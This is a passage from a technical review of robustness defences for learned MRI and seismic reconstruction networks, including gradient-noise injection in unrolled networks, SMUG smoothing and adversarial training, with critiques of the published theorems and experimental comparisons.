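| Learned primal-dual | 0.723 | 0.935 | 0.936 |
| A constrained diffusion model | 0.512 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With noise, the dual-domain denoiser fell from first place to no better than the baseline, and retraining returned it to first place. Across the methods, the rank correlation between noise-free and noisy results rose from 0.04 to 0.61 after retraining. Retraining did not help two constrained diffusion models, which stayed at zero, or one older unrolled network, which dropped from 0.70 to 0.61.

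Maier and colleagues attribute the stability of learned primal-dual to its use of the forward operator at every stage. Using the operator can't be sufficient for stability, because ITNet also uses it throughout and still lost about a third of its score.

Noise made the baseline about six times worse, so a higher score does not necessarily mean a lower error. Learned primal-dual's score rose from 0.723 to 0.935 even though its error grew from 0.0014 to 0.0020. The retrained denoiser's score of 0.958 corresponds to an error of roughly 0.0013, compared with 0.0005 on noise-free data.

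The retraining resembles jittering, but the training noise matched the test noise. The experiment shows that a network can recover when engineers know what noise to expect, but it covers only one radiation dose. Maier and colleagues did not test the retrained networks on noise-free scans, so any loss of accuracy on those scans is unknown.

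## Noise injected into the steps of an unrolled network

Adversarial training and input jittering both disturb the measurements. An unrolled network updates the image several times before returning it, so noise can be added to those updates instead. Guan and Davenport (2024) did this in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Jittering for Inverse Problems*, which ICML published in 2025 under the title *SGD Jittering*.

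### The training algorithm

For each training pair, the software does the following:

1. It computes a starting image $x_0$ from the measurements $y$.
2. At each of $K$ steps, it draws a new Gaussian vector $w_k$ with mean zero and adds it to the gradient:
$$x_{k+1}=x_k-\eta\left(A^\top(Ax_k-y)+f(x_k)+w_k\right)$$
3. It computes the squared error between the last image $x_K$ and the clean image $x$.
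4. It backpropagates this error through all $K$ steps and adjusts the weights of $f$.

A network with ten steps uses ten independent noise vectors per image and draws new ones each time the image is used in training. At test time every $w_k$ is zero, so the trained network runs as an ordinary unrolled network at the usual speed. Guan and Davenport picked one noise level per task based on both accuracy and robustness, so the method needs a search much like the one for input jittering.

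The noise added in the last step never passes through $f$. On average it only adds a constant to the loss, so it doesn't change which weights minimise the average loss.

Many unrolled networks use a *proximal* step instead. They move the image along the gradient of the data term alone and then pass the result through a network $P$:

$$x_{k+1}=P\left(x_k-\eta A^\top(Ax_k-y)\right)$$

$P$ replaces the proximal operator of classical optimisation, which returns an image close to its input but with a lower penalty $r$. In practice, $P$ works like a denoiser. The proximal variant of the defence, SPGD jittering, adds the noise in the gradient step, so $P$ processes the noise from every step, including the last.

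### Noise in the image, the weights or the data

The name "SGD jittering" is confusing because nearly all networks train with some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD usually computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights from a small random batch of examples, which makes the weight updates random. Guan and Davenport also train their networks this way, but they add noise in an inner loop that updates the image while the weights stay fixed.

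Weight noise is a separate technique. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) studies a version that randomly perturbs the weight matrices during training. This penalises the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's curvatures with respect to the weights, and so favours flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Wiemann and colleagues point out that weight noise guards against changes in the parameters, while input noise guards against changes in the data. Noise in the image updates is closer to input noise because it changes the input to $f$.

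*SGD-Net* (2021) is an unrolled network that runs stochastic gradient descent on the image. Each step uses a random subset of the measurements to save computation, so the randomness comes from the data term. Its output is also random at test time, unlike that of a network trained with gradient-noise injection.

### The case for leaving the measurements alone

Guan and Davenport expect noise injected into the updates to cause less bias than adversarial training or input jittering. Suppose $A$ is invertible, there is no measurement noise, and the measurements change from $y$ to $y+v$. The exact inverse would return $A^{-1}(y+v)$, but adversarial training and input jittering both keep the original signal $x$ as the target, so the network learns to ignore part of the measurements. Noise in the updates leaves $y$ correct, and later steps can repair errors from earlier ones.

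They support this with a convergence result. Let $F(x)=\tfrac12\|y-Ax\|^2+r(x)$ be the function that the steps minimise, where $f$ is the gradient of $r$ and has Lipschitz constant $L$. Let $L_{\max}$ be the larger of $L$ and the largest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$. For a suitable step size, the paper states that

$$\min_{k<K}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla F(x_k)\|^2\le\sqrt{\frac{2LL_{\max}}{K}}\,\Big(2\big(F(x_0)-\inf F\big)+\Delta\Big)$$

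where $\Delta$ is the gap between the minimum of $F$ and the sum of the separate minima of its two terms. A small left side means that the image came close to a stationary point at some step.

The right side does not depend on the strength of the noise, so the bound can't hold in general. Suppose $A$ is the identity, $y=0$ and $f(x)=x$, so that $F(x)=\|x\|^2$, and the starting point is a distance $\delta$ from the minimum. With ten steps, the bound is $0.89\,\delta^2$, but the squared gradient starts at $4\delta^2$. If each noise vector has an energy of at least $5\delta^2$, the squared gradient also averages at least $4\delta^2$ at every later step. The theorem the paper relies on concerns methods that pick one term of a sum at random, where $\Delta$ accounts for the noise. Gaussian noise added from outside needs a separate term.

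The result also assumes that $f$ is the gradient of some penalty $r$, which is not true of convolutional networks in general. Guan and Davenport's networks also stop after ten steps, so the argument about bias is best read as an intuition.

### How the noise reaches the final image

The effect of the noise is easiest to follow in denoising, where $A$ is the identity and both paths start at $y$. Let $x'_k$ be the images that the network computes without noise and $x_k$ the images with noise. Subtracting one update from the other gives

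$$x_{k+1}-x'_{k+1}=(1-\eta)(x_k-x'_k)+\eta\left(f(x'_k)-f(x_k)\right)-\eta w_k$$

Each step shrinks the existing deviation by $1-\eta$ and adds new noise, along with any difference in the output of $f$. After $K$ steps, $x_K=x'_K+e+b$ with

$$e=-\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\eta(1-\eta)^{K-1-i}\,w_i,\qquad b=\sum_{i=0}^{K-1}\eta(1-\eta)^{K-1-i}\left(f(x'_i)-f(x_i)\right)$$

Here $e$ is accumulated noise, which does not depend on the weights, and $b$ collects the changes in $f$ that the noise causes.

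Squaring the error of $x_K$ produces the term $\mathbb{E}\|b\|^2$, which Guan and Davenport interpret as a hidden penalty on networks whose output changes when their input does. The penalty is heaviest for the last steps, because later steps shrink the early deviations. With $\eta=0.1$ and ten steps, a change in $f$ has a weight of 0.1 at the last update and 0.043 at the second. At the first update, both paths pass the same image to $f$, so that update adds nothing to the penalty.

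The final image can be biased even though the noise averages to zero at every step. If $f$ is curved, its average output over noisy images differs from its output for the average image, so $b$ does not average to zero.

For other forward operators, the factor $1-\eta$ becomes the matrix $I-\eta A^\top A$, which does not shrink deviations along directions that $A$ does not record. In accelerated MRI, only $f$ can remove noise from the frequencies the scanner skipped. If $f$ did nothing, ten steps with $\eta=0.1$ would leave a skipped frequency with 10% of the energy of a single noise draw and a recorded one with 4.6%.

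Unlike gradient noise, input jittering adds the same vector to the gradient at every step. A change $v$ in the measurements adds $-A^\top v$, which has no component in the skipped frequencies, and also affects the starting image. Gradient noise therefore imitates a disturbance in the measurements less closely, but it also trains $f$ to be stable in the skipped frequencies, about which the data contain no information.

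### Two theorems and a missing term

Guan and Davenport state two theorems about denoising when a small Gaussian disturbance $g$, with average energy $\sigma_g^2$, changes the measurements from $y$ to $y+g$. According to the theorems, training with gradient noise gives an error no higher than standard training does. This holds both for unfamiliar structure, where the correct image is $x+g$, and for average-case robustness, where the correct image is still $x$.

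The theorems make assumptions about the noise and otherwise require only that $f$ be twice differentiable. Neither theorem covers attacks, and both apply only when the forward operator is the identity.

Both proofs compare the training loss with the error at test time. Expanding the training loss in full gives

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-x_K\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|x-x'_K\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|b\|^2-2\,\mathbb{E}\langle x-x'_K,b\rangle+2\,\mathbb{E}\langle e,b\rangle$$

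The product of $e$ with the clean error $x-x'_K$ averages to zero because the two are independent. The last term may not be zero, because the noise that makes up $e$ also causes the changes in $f$ that make up $b$. The later version of the preprint omits this term. The first version kept a product of the noise with the output of $f$ but omitted the term with $x-x'_K$.

The omission matters for the theorem on unfamiliar structure. At test time, the output is $x'_K+g+b_g$, where $b_g$ collects the changes in $f$ that $g$ causes. The disturbance cancels against the new target $x+g$, so the error is

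$$G=\mathbb{E}\|x-x'_K-b_g\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|x-x'_K\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|b_g\|^2-2\,\mathbb{E}\langle x-x'_K,b_g\rangle$$

If the missing term were zero and $b$ behaved exactly like $b_g$, the training loss would equal $G$ plus a constant, and the theorem would follow at once. But for the same network and disturbance, the error for average-case robustness is

$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}=G+\sigma_g^2+2\,\mathbb{E}\langle g,b_g\rangle$$

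Apart from a constant, the two scores therefore differ only by the counterpart of the missing term. This counterpart is negative when the network counteracts the disturbance. Counteracting it improves robustness but harms the reconstruction of new structure.

A small example shows that the theorem on unfamiliar structure can fail. Let the network have two steps with $\eta=0.5$, and let $f(x)=cx$, so that training has only the number $c$ to choose. The network then multiplies the measurements by

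$$\alpha=1-0.75c+0.25c^2$$

and gradient noise with energy $\tau^2$ per step adds $\left(0.25+0.0625(1-c)^2\right)\tau^2$ to the training loss. Suppose the signal has an energy of 1, the measurement noise 0.1, the test disturbance 0.1 and the injected noise 0.32. The accumulated noise $e$ then has the same energy as the test disturbance. Training that starts from $c=0$ gives:

| Training | $c$ | $\alpha$ | Clean error | Average-case robustness error | Error on new structure |
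|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.127 | 0.909 | 0.0909 | 0.1736 | 0.0917 |
| Gradient noise | 0.160 | 0.886 | 0.0915 | 0.1700 | 0.0928 |

Gradient noise makes the network more robust on average but worse at reconstructing the new structure. The differences are small, but the theorem rules out any increase in error. Changing the size of the test disturbance would not resolve this conflict, because the single gain $\alpha$ would have to be larger to lower the error on new structure and smaller to lower the robustness error.

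In the same example, at $c=0.127$, the missing term $2\,\mathbb{E}\langle e,b\rangle$ is $-0.016\,\tau^2$, while the penalty $\mathbb{E}\|b\|^2$ is only $0.001\,\tau^2$. Training can therefore lower the total by making $f$ more sensitive, which is why $c$ rises. A sum can fall while one of its terms grows, so, contrary to the proof, minimising the training loss need not minimise the separate terms that appear in $G$.

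The term is large because $f$ partly cancels the noise. When the sensitivity of $f$ is small, the product with $e$ dominates the penalty, because the product shrinks linearly with the sensitivity and the penalty shrinks quadratically. Gradient noise discourages the complete deviation $e+b$. For small noise, this amounts to a Jacobian penalty on the steps that follow each injection, just as input jittering penalises the Jacobian of the whole network.

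### What is left of the robustness theorem

The theorem on average-case robustness does not depend on the missing term. If the training noise affected the network exactly as the test disturbance does, the training loss would be the robustness error, so minimising it would by definition give the most robust network.

Guan and Davenport try to match the accumulated noise to the test disturbance by choosing noise levels so that the noise has energy $\sigma_g^2$ at every step. Equal energy is not enough, because the test disturbance is the same vector $g$ at every step while the accumulated noise keeps changing. With $\eta=0.1$, the correlation between the accumulated noise and its value ten steps earlier is only 0.35. A network might remove changing noise by averaging over steps, which would not help against a fixed disturbance.

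The algorithm doesn't meet the energy condition either. Training starts exactly at $y$, so there is no accumulated noise at first. If $\eta=0.1$ and every step has the same noise level, the accumulated energy is 1% of the energy of one draw after the first step and 4.6% after the tenth. To keep the accumulated energy at $\sigma_g^2$ throughout, the starting image would need to contain noise, and every draw after that would need 19 times the energy of $g$.

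The end of the proof also assumes that the two networks have equal clean error, a condition missing from the theorem. Standard training minimises clean error, so training with gradient noise can match that error only if several settings of the weights are equally accurate. This is plausible for a large network, and the noise could then lead training to the most stable of them. That explanation is the most convincing version of the idea, but it remains a hypothesis about how large networks train.

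The abstract of Guan and Davenport's ICML version still describes both results as theoretical demonstrations. The derivation establishes the formula for the final deviation, but the claim that gradient noise improves both scores has to rest on experiments.

### Averaging over noise at test time

Li, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *SMUG*, also put noise inside an unrolled MRI network, but they kept it at test time. Their starting point was MoDL, a network that alternates between two operations. A denoiser $D$ cleans the current image, and a data-consistency step then solves a small optimisation problem that pulls the result back towards the measurements:

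$$x_{k+1}=\arg\min_x\ \|Ax-y\|^2+\lambda\|x-D(x_k)\|^2$$

SMUG, short for "smoothed unrolling", applies randomised smoothing, a defence from image classification, to the denoiser in each step. It replaces $D(x_k)$ with the average of $D(x_k+\nu)$ over ten random noise vectors $\nu$, with a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry.

The denoiser first learns to clean noisy copies of the target images. Fine-tuning then combines the reconstruction error with a stability loss. This loss sums, over the steps, the difference between $D(x_k+\nu)$ and $D(x)$, the denoiser's output for the clean image. Using the clean image $x$ in place of $D(x)$ made the network less robust. Li and colleagues also tuned the balance between the two losses to keep clean accuracy close to MoDL's, so the small drop in clean accuracy in their results is partly a design choice.

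They trained on 304 multi-coil images from fastMRI at fourfold acceleration, with eight unrolled steps, and tested on 64. Average scores were:

| Network | Clean PSNR | PSNR with random noise | PSNR under attack | SSIM under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoDL | 29.73 dB | 28.70 dB | 22.91 dB | 0.729 |
| Smoothing around the whole network | 29.82 dB | 29.08 dB | 23.69 dB | 0.763 |
| Smoothing around each complete step | 28.72 dB | 28.61 dB | 25.99 dB | 0.715 |
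| SMUG | 29.39 dB | 29.23 dB | 26.78 dB | 0.737 |

SMUG gained 3.9 dB under attack and lost 0.3 dB on clean data. It did better by this measure than the simpler method of smoothing the whole network, but scored lower in SSIM. The attack took only ten steps and changed the zero-filled image, which is less realistic than changing the k-space data.

The later journal version, *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, moves the attack to k-space and trains on 3,000 scans. Plain averaging can blur detail, so the paper also introduces a weighted variant, in which a small second network sets the weight of each of the ten denoised copies. The learned weights were generally higher for copies with lower error. With a VarNet in place of MoDL, the attack reduced the undefended network's score from 32.83 to 23.78 dB. Under attack, SMUG scored 27.85 dB and the weighted variant 28.26 dB,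 with clean scores of 32.64 and 32.78 dB. This time SSIM under attack also improved, from 0.742 to 0.821 with SMUG and 0.831 with the weighted variant.

The journal version also compares SMUG with adversarial training that used 30 attack steps. On brain scans the two were about equally accurate under attack, but adversarial training lost more accuracy on clean inputs. On knee scans the weighted variant of SMUG led by more than 1 dB at the attack limit used in adversarial training. A defence would not normally lose on the attack it trains against, so either the adversarial training was not very effective, or the ten-step test attack fell further short of the worst case for SMUG than for the adversarially trained network, because SMUG's random noise makes gradients harder to follow.

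SMUG was also less sensitive to the number of steps. Researchers can run an unrolled network for more steps than they trained it with, but MoDL got clearly worse when the number of steps rose from eight to sixteen, while SMUG's score stayed fairly stable.

A theorem in the journal version bounds how far a disturbance can move SMUG's output. Its starting point is that averaging over Gaussian noise smooths any bounded function. If the denoiser's output never has a norm above $M/2$, the smoothed denoiser amplifies changes by at most $M/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The data-consistency step multiplies this by $\rho=\|(A^\top A+I)^{-1}\|$, which is close to 1 if $A$ has weak directions. The bound stays finite as the number of steps grows if

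$$\sigma>\frac{M\rho}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

The experiments were far from meeting this condition. Even if the norm of the whole output image never exceeded 1, $M$ would be 2 and $\sigma$ would have to exceed 0.8, about 80 times the value used. At $\sigma=0.01$, the bound would allow eight steps to amplify a disturbance by a factor of around $10^{15}$. The theorem also limits only the change in the output, not the error. As $\sigma$ increased under a fixed attack, the change kept shrinking, but accuracy improved at first and then declined.

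SMUG's averaging slows the reconstruction of every scan. With ten noisy copies, each step runs the denoiser ten times but solves the data-consistency problem only once, and a reconstruction took about 25 seconds. PSNR stopped improving at around 10 to 12 copies. Neither SMUG paper tests a network that keeps the noisy training but drops the averaging at test time, so it is unclear how much of the robustness requires this extra computation. Gradient-noise injection needs none of it, but Guan and Davenport did not compare their method with SMUG.

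## The three defences measured side by side

Guan and Davenport made the most direct comparison of the three defences by training the same unrolled networks with each one. They invented one of the defences, so the details of their tests matter. The two main tasks were seismic deconvolution and single-coil knee MRI at fourfold acceleration. For each task they built two versions of a ten-step network, one with gradient steps and one with proximal steps.

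Adversarial training used 20 attack steps of size 0.1 and a budget of $\varepsilon=1$, the same budget as in the test results below. Input jitter had a variance of 0.05 for both tasks. Gradient-noise injection, which adds noise to the image updates rather than the measurements, had a variance of 0.1 for seismic data and 0.01 for MRI.

### Seismic deconvolution

To test unfamiliar structure, the researchers added a horizontal layer with a magnitude of 0.1 to the true seismic profiles and changed the measurements to match. The table gives average PSNR in decibels, with the change from standard training in brackets:

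| Version | Training | Clean | Attack | Added layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Standard | 34.64 | 28.85 | 34.57 |
| Gradient | Adversarial | 33.50 (−1.14) | 30.27 (+1.42) | 33.45 (−1.12) |
| Gradient | Input jittering | 32.92 (−1.72) | 30.10 (+1.25) | 32.91 (−1.66) |
| Gradient | Gradient noise | 35.10 (+0.46) | 29.89 (+1.04) | 34.93 (+0.36) |
| Proximal | Standard | 34.91 | 28.78 | 34.81 |
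| Proximal | Adversarial | 32.99 (−1.92) | 31.44 (+2.66) | 32.97 (−1.84) |
| Proximal | Input jittering | 33.02 (−1.89) | 30.56 (+1.78) | 32.91 (−1.90) |
| Proximal | Gradient noise | 35.05 (+0.14) | 29.93 (+1.15) | 34.95 (+0.14) |

Adversarial training protected best against attacks in both versions, but it substantially reduced clean accuracy. A drop of 1.14 dB means about 30% more squared error, and a drop of 1.92 dB means about 56% more. Input jittering scored below adversarial training in every column in the gradient version, and in the proximal version it had the same clean accuracy but less robustness. Jittering also did worse than adversarial training in the U-net results for deconvolution.

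Gradient noise gave the least protection but did not reduce clean accuracy. Part of its gain under attack comes from a higher score before the attack, and the network is only slightly less sensitive than one with standard training. In the gradient version, the attack lowered its score by 5.2 dB, compared with 5.8 dB for standard training and 3.2 dB for adversarial training.

The higher clean accuracy is odd, because standard training minimises the clean error directly. Another method can beat it on test data only by overfitting less or by helping the optimiser find better weights. For a simpler problem, Guan and Davenport suggest that the noise helps training escape local minima. Either way, the standard network had room for improvement, and longer training, early stopping or weight decay might have gained the same 0.46 dB, but the experiments don't include those controls.

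### Knee MRI

For MRI, the unfamiliar structure was a giant cell tumour of the bone.

| Version | Training | Clean | Attack | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Standard | 28.21 | 25.68 | 29.92 |
| Gradient | Adversarial | 27.68 (−0.53) | 27.17 (+1.49) | 27.74 (−2.18) |
| Gradient | Input jittering | 28.18 (−0.03) | 25.05 (−0.63) | 29.97 (+0.05) |
| Gradient | Gradient noise | 28.22 (+0.01) | 26.77 (+1.09) | 30.36 (+0.44) |
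| Proximal | Standard | 27.93 | 22.82 | 29.39 |
| Proximal | Adversarial | 27.20 (−0.73) | 26.78 (+3.96) | 27.13 (−2.26) |
| Proximal | Input jittering | 24.88 (−3.05) | 24.44 (+1.62) | 25.85 (−3.54) |
| Proximal | Gradient noise | 28.15 (+0.22) | 27.56 (+4.74) | 29.76 (+0.37) |

Adversarial training lost less clean accuracy here than on seismic data, but it did badly on the tumour images, where its squared error in the gradient version was about 65% higher than standard training's. Its images were smoother and often lacked fine detail. Gradient noise again matched or slightly beat standard training on clean data. In the gradient version, the standard network lost 2.5 dB under attack. Gradient noise recovered 1.1 dB of that loss, and adversarial training recovered 1.5 dB. The two defences had nearly equal SSIM under attack, at 0.552 and 0.549, compared with 0.382 for standard training.

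The undefended proximal network was far more fragile than the gradient one. The attack reduced its reconstruction quality by 5.1 dB and its SSIM from 0.582 to 0.179. The large gains in the lower half of the table are partly due to this weak baseline.

### Why input jittering did so badly on MRI

Krainovic and colleagues tuned the jitter level for each task and found that jittering made U-nets for MRI clearly more robust. In the gradient version here, jittering left clean accuracy almost unchanged but made the network less robust than it was with no defence. In the proximal version, jittering protected against the attack but lowered clean accuracy by 3 dB, which doubles the squared error.

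Poor tuning is the most likely reason the jittered gradient network did worse than the standard one on both clean and attacked data. The training details list a single jitter variance for MRI, so the two versions seem to have shared it, although the noise barely affected one and badly degraded the other. The jitter level cannot have been tuned thoroughly for the gradient network, because zero jitter is the same as standard training, and a search that included zero should not pick a level that does worse on both kinds of data.

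The first failure looks milder by SSIM, because the jittered gradient network scored 0.420 under attack, above the 0.382 of standard training. The second looks worse, with the jittered proximal network scoring only 0.299 on clean scans. That low score probably comes from a training run that went wrong rather than from too much smoothing, since the adversarially trained network also smoothed its images and still scored 0.533. Neither result is strong evidence of how well input jittering would work in an unrolled MRI network with a suitable noise level.

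### Adversarial training beaten at its own task

In the proximal MRI network, training with gradient noise gave 27.56 dB under attack, compared with 26.78 dB for adversarial training. This is surprising because adversarial training minimises the error under attack, so it should be hard to beat at the attack budget it trained for. The gradient-noise network's score under attack was even higher than the adversarially trained network's 27.20 dB on clean scans.

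The adversarially trained network and the one trained with gradient noise have the same architecture. So if the test attack came close to the worst case, adversarial training stopped too early or got stuck, because weights with a much lower adversarial loss exist. Adversarial training was also so slow that, with equal computing time, its network would have received about one thirty-sixth as many updates as the one with gradient noise. An undertrained network would also lose clean accuracy for reasons unrelated to robustness, so the tables may exaggerate how much adversarial training reduces clean accuracy.

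The other possibility is that the attack was too weak. For the proximal networks, Guan and Davenport describe training a network in the standard way and then searching for the worst-case disturbance, which could mean that they designed the disturbances for the standard network and reused them on the defended ones. Disturbances designed for one method often do little harm to another, as Darestani and colleagues saw, and here all three defended networks lost less than 0.6 dB. If Guan and Davenport did reuse the disturbances, the 4.74 dB gain mostly shows that the defended network has different weak points from the standard one.

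Running a longer attack with several random starts separately against each network would help to tell these explanations apart. *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, which tests networks that average over noise inside every step, computed separate attacks for each method. The weighted variant of SMUG also did better on average than adversarial training on attacked brain scans, so this result can occur without reused disturbances.

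### Spectral normalisation and a diffusion model

Guan and Davenport added two baselines for MRI. The first was the gradient version of the unrolled network with *spectral normalisation*, which limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix and so caps how much a layer can amplify a change in its input. The second was a standard diffusion model (DDPM), which produces an image by removing noise in many small steps.

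| Method | Clean | Attack | Tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 27.71 (−0.50) | 27.09 (+1.41) | 27.92 (−2.00) |
| Diffusion model | 28.17 (−0.04) | 27.13 (+1.45) | 29.72 (−0.20) |

The changes are again relative to standard training of the gradient version. Spectral normalisation produced almost the same gains and losses as adversarial training in all three columns, without any attacks during training. A general limit on the network's sensitivity is therefore enough to produce the poor tumour score, which has little to do with training on attacked data.

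The diffusion model had no special defence, but it was 0.36 dB better than gradient noise under attack and only 0.05 dB worse on clean data. Gradient noise was 0.64 dB better on the tumour images. The researchers had adapted the diffusion model to fit the same GPU memory as the other methods, which may have hurt its performance, although it still had ten times as many parameters as the unrolled networks. Its robustness is also harder to measure, because an attacker has to follow gradients through many random steps and an ordinary attack can easily miss the worst case.

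*Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* compared its networks with another diffusion model, Score-MRI, and found that it performed only slightly worse than SMUG under attack. But Score-MRI was less accurate than SMUG on clean scans and took nearly five minutes per scan.

### Training speed

Guan and Davenport measured how many items per second each method processed on the same device:

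| Training | Seismic, gradient | Seismic, proximal | MRI, gradient | MRI, proximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.69 | 16.78 | 5.23 | 6.23 |
| Adversarial | 1.53 | 1.12 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Input jittering | 22.80 | 16.44 | 5.20 | 6.17 |
| Gradient noise | 22.72 | 14.52 | 5.27 | 6.07 |

Adversarial training was about 15 times slower than standard training on seismic data, 21 times slower for the gradient MRI network and 37 times slower for the proximal MRI network. With 20 attack steps, the expected factor based on the number of passes through the network is 21. Gradient noise added almost no training time in three of the four cases and 16% in the proximal seismic network. Training the gradient MRI network was slightly faster with gradient noise, which must be measurement error, since drawing noise can't save time.

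Like the earlier U-net timings, these figures leave out the search for a noise level, but the margin is much larger here. On gradient MRI, an engineer could try 20 noise levels in the time of one adversarial run.

### Problems with the tests of unfamiliar structure

In the seismic table, the scores for profiles with an added layer are nearly the same as the clean scores. A thin layer covers so few pixels that losing it barely changes the average. Suppose a profile has 500 rows and a maximum brightness of 1, and its reconstruction has a PSNR of 33.5 dB. Erasing a layer one row thick with a magnitude of 0.1 would lower the score by only 0.2 dB.

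In the example images from the gradient version, the adversarially trained network fails to show the layer, while the one trained with gradient noise recovers it clearly. Yet adding the layer lowered the average score less for the adversarially trained network (0.05 dB) than for the gradient-noise network (0.17 dB). The images are therefore better evidence than the scores, even though they are only selected examples. A more useful test would have measured how much of the layer's strength each network recovers, averaged over many profiles.

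The tumour images all come from one patient. According to Radiopaedia, an online collection of radiology cases, the patient had six months of pain in the right knee and a well-defined lesion at the lower end of the thigh bone that had broken through the back of the bone. One case can show that a network is able to reconstruct such a tumour, but not how often it would do so or whether the same holds for smaller or fainter lesions.

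These images also differ from the training data in ways other than the tumour. Radiopaedia publishes finished images, not raw scanner data, so the researchers presumably computed the k-space measurements from them. Such measurements fit the forward model exactly, which may be why standard training scored 1.7 dB higher on the tumour images than on ordinary test scans. Gradient noise and input jittering improved by about as much in the gradient version, but adversarial training gained only 0.06 dB. Its deficit could come from smoothing healthy bone and muscle across the image rather than from losing the tumour. Scoring the lesion separately, or adding healthy knee images from the same source as a control, would show which is the case.

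Guan and Davenport also checked their theorems on a toy problem. A small network had to denoise points in the plane whose true position was always the origin, with a noise variance of 0.01, 200 training points and 50 test points. When they moved the true position to (0.005, 0), the network trained with gradient noise came closest to it.

That shift is a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. A network that ignored its input and always returned the origin would miss the new position by 0.005, a smaller error than that of most networks that responded to the measurements. The test therefore mainly measures how tightly a network's outputs cluster around the old answer, rather than how well it reproduces something new.

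### Tuning, budgets and chance

For denoising, Guan and Davenport show results for a range of noise levels and identify the best level for each of several attack budgets. For seismic data and MRI, they list only the chosen values. If they used the test images to choose the values, the results for gradient noise are somewhat too good.

The tables show adversarial training at only one training budget, although a smaller budget, or a loss that mixes clean and attacked images, would have given up some robustness for better clean accuracy. The researchers chose a compromise between robustness and clean accuracy for gradient noise, but compared it with an adversarially trained network fixed at one end of its range. A fair comparison would vary the strength of both defences and compare their clean accuracy at equal robustness. The paper plots results for several attack strengths, but the tables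 all use $\varepsilon=1$.

None of the tables has error bars, and PSNR varies a lot from scan to scan. Wattad and colleagues report standard deviations of 4.8 to 5.0 dB between images for a transformer on fastMRI data. With a spread of 5 dB, an average over 100 test images would be uncertain by about 0.5 dB. Comparisons between networks are more precise, because every network reconstructs the same images and a difficult scan lowers all their scores. The relevant figures would be how much the difference between networks varies from image to image, and how much results vary between training runs that start from different random weights.

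Some differences clearly mean nothing, such as the 0.01 dB by which gradient noise leads on clean scans in gradient MRI. Gradient noise does consistently beat standard training, scoring higher in all 12 comparisons in the two main tables, and by SSIM as well. But the 12 comparisons involve only four pairs of networks. If the noise made no difference and each pair were a coin toss, gradient noise would win all four one time in 16. Guan and Davenport write in their ICML summary that the method "significantly improves robustness and generalization", but this is not a statistical finding.

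### The closest thing to a replication

No independent group appears to have repeated these experiments, although Guan and Davenport have released their code. The closest check is *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, although its method also adds noise at test time. The paper used similar training settings for most methods, and its brain-scan results resemble those from the gradient version of the knee experiment, with adversarial training losing more accuracy on clean inputs. But SMUG had an advantage because the researchers had tuned its loss function to preserve that accuracy.

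The paper also found that adversarial training protected less well against disturbances not used in training, including random noise and a change in the share of k-space that the scanner samples.

These results support the claim that adding noise inside the steps can protect an MRI network while losing less clean accuracy than adversarial training does. The experiments did not test the claim about unfamiliar structure, because the researchers varied the noise, the sampling and the number of steps but not the anatomy.

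## Why robustness to noise can erase unfamiliar structure

Poor training may partly explain why the adversarially trained networks did badly on the tumour and the thin rock layer in Guan and Davenport's tests. A more basic reason, which applies to every reconstruction method, is that a disturbance of the measurements can be identical to the signal from a new structure.

### One measurement with two explanations

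Suppose the measurements change from $y$ to $y+e$, and some structure $g$ satisfies $Ag=e$. The object may still be the original image $x$, with $e$ as noise, or it may now be $x+g$, recorded correctly. The network receives the same measurements in both cases, so it returns the same image $h$, but the correct image is $x$ in the first case and $x+g$ in the second.

For any output $h$, the two squared errors satisfy

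$$\|x-h\|^2+\|x+g-h\|^2=\tfrac12\|g\|^2+2\,\big\|h-(x+\tfrac12 g)\big\|^2$$

The last term can't be negative, so the errors add up to at least $\tfrac12\|g\|^2$, and no training method can make both small. The output $x+\tfrac12 g$, which shows the new structure at half strength, reaches this lower bound with an error of $\tfrac14\|g\|^2$ in each case. Averaging over images gives the same bound for the sum of average-case robustness and error on unfamiliar structure, because Guan and Davenport define both scores with the disturbance $Ag$.

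The floor rises as the singular value shrinks. In the two-pattern example, a disturbance of 0.05 in the measurement of the broad gradient corresponds to a change of 0.05 in the image, and the floor is 0.00125. The stripes have a singular value of 0.01, so the same disturbance in their measurement corresponds to new stripes of strength 5, and the floor is 12.5. The conflict between robustness and new structure is therefore severe in directions with small singular values and slight in directions with large ones.

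The conflict is smaller if no plausible structure could have caused the disturbance. For instance, if real stripes never exceed strength 1, a reading of 0.05 must be mostly noise.

### How training divides the error

Suppose several training examples have the same measurements. A share $p$ of them show the old image $x$ plus the new structure $g$, and the rest show only $x$. The squared error is lowest when the network returns $x+pg$, so with $p=0.01$ the structure appears at 1% of its true strength. If nothing like the structure occurs in the training data, $p$ is zero and the network minimizes the training loss by returning $x$.

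Adversarial training lowers $p$ further because it adds examples with measurements $y+e$ and the same target $x$. Input jittering adds examples of the same kind, but its noise rarely resembles a particular structure.

Adversarial and random noise of the same size can have very different effects on small features. Suppose a network denoises a 320 × 320 image with noise of standard deviation 0.01 per pixel, and the image contains a 10 × 10 pixel lesion that differs from its surroundings by 0.2. The lesion has a Euclidean norm of 2, while the noise over the whole image has a norm of about 3.2. An attack with the same norm as the noise could therefore imitate the lesion or cancel it completely. Random noise almost never does this, because its component along the lesion's shape has a standard deviation of only 0.01, which is 200 times smaller than the lesion's norm.

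A network that has to cope only with random noise can therefore keep the lesion, but one that has to resist every disturbance of length 3.2 can't distinguish it from an attack. Jitter with the same total energy as the noise would raise the standard deviation along the lesion's shape only to 0.014. A jittered network may still lose the lesion, because training on data that contains nothing similar doesn't require it to learn to reproduce such a structure.

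### Why both scores can still improve

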